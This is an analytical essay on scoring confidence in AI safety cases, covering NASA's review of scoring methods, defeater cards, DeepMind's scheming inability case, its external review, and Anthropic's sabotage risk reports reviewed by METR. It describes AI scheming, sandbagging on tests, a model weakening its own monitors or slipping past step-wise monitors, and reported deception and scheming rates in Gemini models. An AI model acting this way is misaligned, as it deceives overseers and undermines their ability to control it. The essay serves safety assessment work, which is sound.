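Ranking safety cases by score can put them in the wrong order, because authors differ in how finely they divide an argument. Suppose one team writes a safety case with seven components, each at 99.3 per cent confidence. A second team studies the same system more closely and writes a case with 14 components, each at 99.5 per cent. Under the product method, the first case scores 95.2 per cent and the second 93.2. The second team has better support for every component, but its case ranks lower and would fail a pass mark of 95 per cent.

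An author could exploit this by leaving assumptions unstated. Four of the seven components in the cyberattack fragment are side-claims, which spell out assumptions that a less careful author would omit. Removing them raises the score from 17 to 43 per cent (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8), though the argument still depends on those assumptions.

An author who is candid about doubts may get a lower score than one who leaves them out, because real assessors are more likely to judge what is on the page than to notice what is missing. The laws of probability don't cause this, since an ideal assessor of the shorter version would allow for the omissions by lowering the remaining figures.

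Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a score by hand to reward an argument that proceeds in smaller, better justified steps. Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. If an adjustment determines which of two cases ranks higher, the ranking comes from the assessor's opinion, which the assessor could have given without any numbers.

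Scores are more useful within a single case, where they can help a team decide what to work on. On the assumed figures, answering the defeater about detection would raise the fragment's score from 17 to 25 per cent, while answering the one about the shutdown test would raise it only to 20. To rank defeaters, Barrett and colleagues add this gain to the probability that the defeater will stand, then divide the sum by the effort of investigating it. Detection gets a priority of (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the shutdown test (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first. The gains are so much smaller than the probabilities that they hardly affect the result, and the team would have to try different weights before relying on it.

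*CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, likewise says that numerical doubt "is not used for overall decisions". It recommends using the numbers to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments written for different levels of risk. Finding weak parts is fairly safe because the argument's structure stays the same. Comparing arguments is riskier unless they are divided in the same way.

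### NASA's study of twelve scoring methods

Other formulas might do better. In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six used theories that distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it, and one used weighted averages.

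For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' worked example, then changed it to see whether the answer was still plausible. Where they could, they kept the original weights and rules, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three this way because those lacked a suitable worked example.

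In six of the methods, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence for others. In one counterexample with 21 hazards, the top-level claim scored 0.80 when the evidence for all of them was good. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08. Three methods were this sensitive to how analysts divided up the hazards. In this example, dividing the hazards more finely raised the score, whereas under the product method it lowers it.

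Other faults were specific to individual methods. In one method, confidence that the system was safe would drop only from 90 to 86 per cent if the analysts' confidence that they had found all the hazards fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent. Another method included a question about whether there was information on the competence of the engineers who compiled and checked a list of hazards. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn top marks on that question, because the record is information about their competence.

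Only two of the proposals came with any empirical test. In one test, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about as much as the students differed from themselves when they judged the same step twice. That is encouraging, but the method's inventors had used the same experiment to set its parameters. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that the proposed method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't test whether it does.

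Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for a scoring method. First, different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Second, acceptable arguments that different people write for the same system should get similar scores. Third, systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. The panel of language models did well on something like the first test, but a method that always gave a score of "medium" would pass it too. The second test matters most for ranking rival cases, and the example of the two teams shows how the product method can fail it.

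Few of the twelve proposals explained what decision a given score should lead to. The one-page summary that Barrett and colleagues designed for executives deciding whether to release a model has the same gap. It has separate indicators for evidence quality, argument quality, expert agreement and numerical confidence. In their illustration the numerical confidence is low, and they expect that it would often be low in a realistic case, even one that had passed every other check of Assurance 2.0. They imagine that the executive would then ask questions, but they give no rule for how much low numerical confidence should count against a good argument.

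### A different formula for each kind of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend the product and the sum of doubts only in special circumstances, because the results are always low for a large case and take little account of how the argument works. Their new method chooses a formula according to why a claim has several sub-claims. Suppose there are three, with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

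| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the possible problems | average of the three | 85% |
| Each is an independent argument for the same claim | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

In the second row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the assessors' confidence in the later sub-claims if the earlier ones are true.

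Nearly identical inputs can therefore give anything from 61 to 99.7 per cent. The range is reasonable because the four arguments differ, but it makes the choice of formula more important than the exact probabilities. Authors who want a high score have a motive to present steps that must all succeed as if any one of them were enough.

When Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the seven-day example, the new method made no difference. Revision depends on detection, and removal depends on both, but the probabilities for the three sub-claims already allowed for this. Multiplying them was therefore correct, and gives 22 per cent if the side-claim about delays is left out. The score is low because, given those inputs, the developer probably would not complete all three steps in a week.

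They also argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method, because they score an argument only after it has passed a logical check and the team has dealt with every defeater. A case with worthless evidence about one hazard would fail before anyone scored it. This is a good answer for deciding whether to accept a case, but it helps less with ranking cases that may all have passed. For example, two sub-claims at 99 and 90 per cent average 94.5. If the case's author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 99, the average rises to 98.2.

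Bloomfield and Rushby consider a similar example contrived, because an argument usually has natural divisions and each part of a divided test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Weighting each part by its share of the risk would also remove the effect, but someone would have to choose the weights, as in a ranking by several criteria.

### Independent lines of argument

Adding an independent argument for the same claim raises the score. In 2003, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood studied how such diversity affects confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program has no unreachable code. Testing gives them 95 per cent confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90 per cent. If the two methods are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5 per cent.

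The gain from adding a second argument depends on how independent the two are. Two arguments at 49 per cent each would give 74 per cent if they were independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49, if both rule out the same problems, to 98, if they rule out different ones. For the cyberattack fragment, Barrett and colleagues suggest criminals' online chat groups and reports shared by companies' security teams as sources of early warning. If each source would reveal 80 per cent of novel attacks within a day and they miss attacks independently, together they would reveal 96 per cent. If both miss the same well-hidden attacks, the total stays at 80 per cent.

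AI developers may often face this problem. For example, a developer may rely on tests showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities and that its safeguards work. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, both sets of results could be misleading.

Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about independence by multiplying the combined confidence by the confidence that the arguments are independent. If assessors are only 90 per cent sure that testing and static analysis are independent enough, confidence falls from 99.5 to about 89.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when independence is doubtful. But testing alone gives 95 per cent, and a second argument that agrees with the first should not lower confidence. Even if the two overlap completely, the 95 per cent from testing remains, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about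 99 per cent. Under the multiplication rule, an assessor would rank a case with two lines of argument below the same case with one of them removed.

### Counting eliminated defeaters

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a way to measure confidence in a claim without using probabilities. In their approach, eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as engineers identify reasons to doubt the claim ("defeaters") and eliminate them. The measure is a count, such as eight defeaters eliminated out of ten, but that count does not mean the claim is 80 per cent likely.

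Counting answered doubts rewards a team for resolving them, but it has some of the same faults as the scores. If a team has answered eight doubts out of ten, one of the remaining two may be fatal and the eight it answered may all have been trivial. Finding an eleventh doubt that it can't yet answer lowers its count to eight out of eleven, so searching harder makes the team look worse. It could also raise its count to 18 out of 20 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them all.

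Barrett and colleagues also ask how confidence changes when a reviewer doubts the shutdown test and the developer answers the doubt, but they leave the question open. Confidence may only return to its earlier level, or it may end up higher because the claim has survived a challenge. The answer probably depends on how likely the challenge was to succeed if the claim was false. Surviving a search by hostile experts is therefore much better evidence than surviving a question that anyone could have answered.

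Two safety cases are easier to compare if both teams work from the same list of doubts. If one team has answered every doubt the other team answered, and several more, its case is better in this respect however anyone weights the doubts. If each team has answered some doubts that the other hasn't, someone has to judge which of those doubts matter.

### Recording why someone dismissed a doubt

Any of these measures gives authors a reason to improve the number instead of the system. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that people can manipulate confidence scores to make a case look more rigorous than it is. They define "defeater hacking" as omitting, misclassifying or selectively including doubts to make a case look robust. For example, a team might answer many small objections in detail and never mention a systemic one.

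Their remedy is a standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. The card covers what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised or reviewed it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. Gohar and colleagues think the reasons are especially important when a team dismisses a doubt, because a later reviewer can then check them. For the doubt about the shutdown test, a card might contain the following:

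- Claim affected: the developer takes the model offline within one day.
- Source: an outside reviewer with experience of emergency planning, who found that managers had ignored similar procedures.
- Severity: high, because the seven-day limit depends on this step.
- Reason for dismissal: an independent body can now order the shutdown, so the company's managers no longer decide alone.
- Assumption: that body can reach a decision within hours, including at weekends.
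- Remaining risk: the company might challenge the order.
- When to reopen: after any drill that takes longer than a day, or any change in the body's powers.
- Disagreement: the reviewer accepts the change but wants an unannounced drill.

A reader can dispute any of these entries, but can't dispute an entry that is only the number 0.8. The card also keeps the reviewer's objection after the team has dismissed it, and lists the events that should make later maintainers of the safety case reconsider the doubt.

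One of the published cards concerns a drone that has to detect other aircraft. The drone's safety argument assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. A simple diagram of the argument would have shown the sensors as backing each other up, and a formula for independent evidence would have given the claim a high score.

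There is still little evidence that the cards work. Gohar and colleagues tried them on two systems, a drone and a molecular device, and published twelve more examples. They have not yet tested whether reviewers who use the cards find more faults, and they concede that filling in the cards takes time. Recording a doubt on a card also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. BAE's own records, for example, listed the Nimrod's fatal fire hazard as open. The cards cannot prevent defeater hacking either, because a reader cannot tell from completed cards which doubts the team chose to leave out. Gohar and colleagues suggest checking the cards against records of past failures and having third parties assess the case.

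## Google DeepMind's scheming case and the counter-cases against it

An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A scheming coding assistant might weaken the software that monitors it and describe the change as routine maintenance. Developers can't rule out scheming just by watching a model, because a scheming model would behave well whenever it thought somebody was watching.

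In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model. The case appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and colleagues. DeepMind made an inability argument, claiming that the model could not do severe harm even if it had bad aims. This meant DeepMind didn't have to show what the model's aims were, which is harder. A year later, an outside team published a review with three counter-cases.

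### Two abilities a schemer would need

The argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developer's, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. The other is stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both branches are right, the conclusion follows deductively.

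DeepMind supported the need for awareness with what it called expert consensus, citing two earlier works on how AI could escape human control. It supported the need for stealth by comparing AI to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people are. DeepMind considered sabotage of code, of research, and of decisions that people make with the model's help.

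The second branch rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a stealth test in which the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many requests as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model does best by working out what it can get away with. In one awareness test, the task requires more text than the model's own configuration file allows it to produce, so the model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing the file.

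Gemini 3 Pro, which followed in November 2025, solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google DeepMind described its performance as broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models. In one stealth test, however, models that DeepMind told to sabotage people's decisions swayed those decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

DeepMind also published reasons why its case might be wrong. An AI might write code that human reviewers can't follow, act before they can respond, or have so many opportunities for harm that it needs little stealth. A company might supervise AI less closely than its staff, because there is too much output to read or because supervision costs money. The tests might be too hard or too unlike real sabotage for failure to be good evidence that a model is incapable of it. Better software around the model might raise its scores,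 and a model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had also tested very few people for comparison, and their results were noisy. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

### Four person-months of review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, appeared on 27 April 2026. Barrett had worked on scoring the cyberattack argument, and Bloomfield co-invented Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, whereas the research group METR has had access to internal material when reviewing Anthropic's reports. Phuong clarified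 the top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing one another. The team then examined the scope of the case, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, checked the logic, weighed the evidence and wrote the counter-cases. To counter confirmation bias in Google DeepMind's case, they followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They had noticed many of the problems on first reading. If they had been in closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

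Much of the missing information concerned what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The top-level claim covered any severe harm by a misaligned model, but the argument dealt only with scheming. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it as research.

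The reviewers also modelled the whole system as 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model. The other components might supply what the language model lacks. It could learn from notes saved in earlier sessions how people supervise it, and it could get past monitors that check one step at a time by taking a series of steps that each look harmless.

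Some of the findings are about form, such as the criticism that DeepMind attaches evidence directly to claims without a step explaining the connection. The reviewers were applying rules that Bloomfield helped to write, so these findings matter less than objections that would hold under any method.

### Does a saboteur need stealth?

The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without being unusually good at hiding. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

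DeepMind's diagram of the argument includes the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is a clear counter-example to that claim as worded, but Knight Capital is not, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

However, both events were accidents, and DeepMind was arguing about sabotage. People who make an honest mistake have nothing to hide, so their mistakes don't show how much stealth a saboteur needs. The CrowdStrike failure is still relevant because a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and, if anyone noticed, blame carelessness. The failure makes the employee comparison weaker than DeepMind assumed. But it doesn't show how easily a person or a model could find such an update on purpose, or that a model with poor stealth could cause a similar failure.

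The reviewers also doubted that a schemer needs both abilities. A model without situational awareness might find everything it needs in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their supervision. This matters a good deal for the second branch. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent sure that a model lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks awareness, and the two doubts are independent. If a schemer needs both abilities, the assessors can be 99 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one. If either ability is enough, they can be only 81 per cent sure that it lacks both. The 99 per cent figure is too high if the model recognised both sets of tests.

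### How strongly the tests support the case

The reviewers graded the test results by how well they distinguish each claim from its negation, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They graded in words because numerical grades would have required highly subjective probabilities and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
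| The model does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

Two of the stealth tests provided most of the support. In one, the model had to complete a forbidden action and hide the evidence, and in the other it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. The customer support test was less informative because a model might fail it through poor planning. The reviewers counted two of the five stealth tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

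The eleven awareness tests also amounted to only about three distinct ones. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish the task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in log files. A model could fail any of the eleven by giving up too soon or using its tools badly, even if it understood its situation.

These grades describe how much support the test results add, not how likely the claims are to be true. Someone who had worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro for months might be nearly certain that it lacked the stealth of the most skilled humans and still grade the tests' support as "weak". But DeepMind's case relied almost entirely on the tests, so a regulator who had only the case would have little other evidence. The reviewers thought that grading forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but they did not find the grades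 directly useful.

### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case holds that DeepMind was not justified in relying on its tests. It has six parts, and the reviewers consider any one of them enough if it is strong:

- The model might have been sandbagging.
- The awareness tests cover too little.
- The stealth tests overlap, and only two of them provide much support.
- Testing a model from the outside can't show that failures are as rare as a high-stakes decision requires.
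- The tests can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it.
- DeepMind gave no reason to think that tests of behaviour are sufficient by themselves.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for the situational awareness tests, because a model needs some situational awareness to realise that it is being tested and fail deliberately. The low scores are therefore most trustworthy if the model lacks the ability that the tests are supposed to measure. The objection about rare failures applies much more widely than to DeepMind's case, since testing alone can't show that an airliner is safe enough either.

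The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not explain who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. An AI can act faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. People checking its work get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. If AI also helps write the software that monitors AI, it can weaken that oversight. DeepMind had raised several of these points itself. The safety case's reviewers credit it with ten of the 20 defeaters on their list, which it had stated but not resolved.

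The third counter-case is that test results for a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. Developers update models continually, so results for one version may not apply to the next. A model in internal use might tamper with the software that tests it. Commercial pressure might lead managers to weaken safeguards, and staff might lack the competence or the freedom to object. Nearly every AI developer that relies on capability tests faces the same objections, and the reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

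All three counter-cases undercut DeepMind's argument, but none is an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm, so a reader could accept all three and still believe the model is harmless.

### DeepMind's later documents

DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro addresses some of the review's concerns, although it appeared five months earlier. DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging and had people read samples of the model's reasoning. DeepMind found several places where the model showed it knew it was in an artificial environment, but no examples of sandbagging. This is some evidence that the scores were genuine. It would be stronger if the model had never recognised the tests, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform without mentioning it in its reasoning.

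The report also shows DeepMind using the inability argument to assess Gemini 3 Pro, a model that it released. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind called this part of its assessment exploratory.

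The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment. A new version, published on 17 April 2026, ten days before the review, defines a level of stealth and awareness at which DeepMind could no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. DeepMind deems the risk acceptable if a model is below this level and every other level in the framework. If a model reaches this level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, taking into account its safeguards and the model's tendencies. DeepMind requires a safety case only at higher levels, such as the ability to automate AI research.

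A model's failure to reach the level now counts towards accepting its risk, so it matters more whether the tests can show that failure. The reviewers' "weak" grades apply to this step. The margin below the level may also be shrinking. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on its misalignment tests for that model but judged it too inconsistent to reach a level.

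Other researchers have tested for scheming tendencies directly. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the software running the scenarios provoked them more strongly. Reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. A developer can tolerate such tendencies in a model that can't act on them effectively, but they matter more as the inability argument weakens.

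### Open defeaters at an imaginary robot company

In August 2026 a second team led by Barrett, again including Bloomfield, tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a component in a larger one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

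Barrett and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people who accept a safety case could be made to show that they understand it. They propose that decision-makers write down what they understand, what they take on trust from experts and why, and what they don't understand. For each gap, decision-makers would have to record whether the decision depends on it. They would then take tests to check the statement, such as explaining the argument unaided, predicting what would follow if a safeguard proved unreliable, or finding an error planted by an expert. The people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case would probably have struggled with these tests. The team has designed the tests but has not yet tried them on anyone.

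DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp. It assumed oversight by Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also covered only severe harm, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's inability argument was really an argument about control, because it depended on people supervising the model.

The top-level claim of their new case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allot half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming. For scheming that affects the robots' code, the case no longer relies on supervisors being able to outwit the agent. Engineers would instead plant harmful changes in the code and measure how many the review process catches. Physical limits on the robots would give some protection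 if the review missed a harmful change.

The team listed 18 defeaters for this case and had settled only one. These are some of the others:

| Defeater | Severity |
|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than its supervisors can respond | High |
| The different parts of the code review may fail for the same reason | High |
| The model may recognise tests and change its behaviour | High, but only for the inability argument |
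| Nobody has explained where the 1 in 10,000 target comes from | Moderate |
| Employees may behave in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent | High, and more evidence can't resolve it |

Barrett and colleagues write that open defeaters "should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail". But Barrett and Bloomfield had written in their April review that if a case has unmitigated defeaters, "the residual risks cannot be accepted". The two statements seem to conflict, though Barrett and Bloomfield contributed to both.

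They are easier to reconcile if they concern different decisions. The April review applied the standards for deploying a model. RobotCorp had stopped considering deployment because its team couldn't make a good enough case, and was deciding whether to pay for more safety work. A manager can reverse that funding decision later. An open defeater can be a good reason both to not deploy an agent and to fund research on it.

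But RobotCorp would eventually have to decide whether to deploy the agent, and the doubt about employees would remain. If every defeater had to be gone by then, RobotCorp could never deploy it. However, the April review also allows defeaters to remain as residual doubts if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. An "unmitigated" defeater would then be one that nobody has answered or assessed. On this reading the statements are compatible, because a case with an open defeater can't be accepted for now but could still be accepted later. The review is not consistent about this, though, because an appendix says that a completed safety case should have no defeaters.

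RobotCorp's case does not meet even the milder standard. The team did not assess the residual risk because the case was too immature. Yet in one of its tests, the decision-maker must explain why the weakness over situational awareness is an "accepted residual risk" and does not block deployment. Under the April rule, nobody could have accepted that risk until it had been assessed.

Barrett and colleagues also call DeepMind's case "not sound", partly because of its unresolved defeaters. This criticism is fair if DeepMind used the case to justify a deployment, but if the case was research, it deserves the same allowance as RobotCorp's unfinished case.

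### Attacks and answers

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory of which arguments stand when some of them attack others. The theory ignores what the arguments are about and needs only a list of arguments and a record of which attacks which. It gives each argument a status:

- An argument is accepted if nothing attacks it, or if all the arguments that attack it are rejected.
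- It is rejected if at least one accepted argument attacks it.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

Sometimes these rules allow more than one set of answers. The cautious policy is to start with the arguments that nothing attacks, apply the rules step by step, and leave everything else undecided.

The sandbagging part of the first counter-case shows how this works. A is DeepMind's argument from the low test scores. B is the objection that the model might have done badly on purpose, and it attacks A. If nobody answers B, it is accepted and A is rejected. Suppose DeepMind replies, as it could for Gemini 3 Pro, that it looked for sandbagging and found none. This reply, C, attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted, B is rejected and A is accepted again, even though the scores are no better as evidence than before.

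A critic can then attack C with a further objection, D, that a model might hide its sandbagging from anyone who reads its reasoning. If D goes unanswered, D is accepted, C is rejected, B is accepted and A is rejected again. The result depends on which side made the last good point, so a regulator has to keep the discussion open long enough for both sides to reply.

The first counter-case has five other parts, and each attacks A separately. DeepMind would have to answer all six, because a single accepted attack is enough to reject A. The theory also treats every attack as genuine, so an unanswered silly objection would defeat a good safety case. Someone has to decide which objections count, as the licensing boards did for Yucca Mountain.

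### When the case and the counter-case attack each other

The second counter-case can lead to a tie. DeepMind's argument, A, is that people will supervise the model as effectively as they supervise employees, so the model would need top human-level stealth. A stronger version of the counter-case, B, would be that people will supervise the model less effectively than they supervise employees, so the model would need less stealth. These conclusions contradict each other, so A and B attack each other.

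Dung's rules then allow three answers: A is accepted and B rejected, B is accepted and A rejected, or both are undecided. The cautious policy starts by accepting arguments that nothing attacks. Since A and B are both attacked, it accepts neither.

Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol showed how a preference between arguments can break such a tie. In their version of the theory, an attack fails if the attacked argument is preferred to the attacker. Suppose assessors prefer B because DeepMind's comparison with employees was mostly intuition, whereas B is based on specific ways in which supervising an AI is harder. A's attack on B then fails. Nothing else attacks B, so B is accepted and A is rejected.

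Trevor Bench-Capon's version bases the preference on values. Each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. If A promotes the benefits of using the model and B promotes safety, an audience that puts safety first will accept B. This makes sense for deciding what to do, but it is a poor way to find out whether people supervise AI less effectively than they supervise employees, since the answer doesn't depend on what anyone values.

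Preferences also help explain residual doubts. A decision-maker who leaves a small doubt in place still recognises it as an objection but judges the safety case strong enough to withstand it. In Amgoud and Cayrol's terms, the doubt attacks the case but the attack fails. If RobotCorp's managers left the doubt about how employees will behave in place, they would need to explain why they preferred the case to the doubt, and a risk assessment could give them a reason.

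The reviewers' actual counter-case is less ambitious than B. They argue only that DeepMind has not justified its claim about oversight. DeepMind's argument that oversight will work doesn't attack this objection, because repeating a claim doesn't support it. The objection therefore attacks A without being attacked in return, and if DeepMind leaves it unanswered, even the cautious policy rejects A. A critic can thus be in a stronger position by arguing that a safety claim is unjustified than by arguing that the model is dangerous.

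### Is the burden of proof a preference?

Under the cautious policy, a tie leaves A undecided, but a regulator still has to decide whether the company may use the model. If the developer bears the burden of proof, as the applicant did at Yucca Mountain, the regulator's answer is no, because the developer needed to establish A and has not.

This gives the critics the same result as a preference for B, but the regulator doesn't endorse their argument. The difference matters if someone later relies on B in a dispute where they, rather than the developer, bear the burden of proof. Suppose a customer sues a developer for negligence and has to prove that its supervision was inadequate. If the regulator had preferred B, the customer could cite that decision in support of B. If the regulator had refused permission only because of the burden of proof, B would still be undecided and the customer would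 have to prove it.

The burden of proof is therefore better understood as a rule about what to do when an argument is undecided. It comes from the value judgement that wrongly allowing a dangerous system is worse than wrongly refusing a safe one. But lawmakers make that judgement once, for a whole class of decisions, so the regulator doesn't have to repeat it for each pair of arguments.

Because of the burden of proof, a regulator doesn't have to rank a safety case against its counter-case. But if a company is choosing between two models and each model's safety case ties with its counter-case, the burden of proof rules out both models. If the company must use one of them anyway, it needs another rule for choosing.

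## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case had access only to public documents. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, has had much more access to internal information at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR assessed a series of documents that Anthropic calls risk reports.

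A risk report contains an argument and evidence, as a safety case does, but its purpose is different. A safety case must show that the risk is below a level that somebody has set as acceptable. A risk report estimates how large the risk is, and an unwelcome estimate doesn't mean the report has failed. Someone else can use the estimate to make a decision, but has to decide separately how much risk to accept.

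### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for obligations that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, asked whether the company's models might act on their own against its intentions and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 supported the rating:

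- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- When it takes on complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even if someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Bowman and colleagues also examined nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly do poor safety research, poison its successors' training data, or sway decisions inside a government. For each route, they listed the obstacles and estimated how much protection these gave.

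The first two claims are inability arguments like DeepMind's. The third concerns the model's aims, which DeepMind had avoided having to discuss.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and samples of raw data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff, had the company fill in a checklist of facts on which METR's judgement would depend, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

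METR graded the evidence and the reasoning for each claim separately, then stated whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with the overall conclusion and with the claims about all nine routes, but only "mostly" with the second and third general claims. A model that sabotages a long experiment has to plan a lot, and much of that planning would probably show in its written reasoning. But METR thought a model could have a simple thought, such as recognising a test or leaning towards a bad aim, without writing it down. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

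If Opus 4 could reason in this way, Anthropic had weaker grounds both for trusting its monitoring and for believing that the model had no dangerous goals. The three claims were therefore not independent protections. METR still thought such reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR also had smaller objections to evidence that gave Anthropic's case little support. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which text planted in a document hijacks a model, as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were almost unrelated. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because staff give weak models less to do. METR replied that a patient model might still pretend, to mislead researchers about long-term trends.

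METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A reader who finds a flaw in an argument needs to know this to judge how much the flaw matters.

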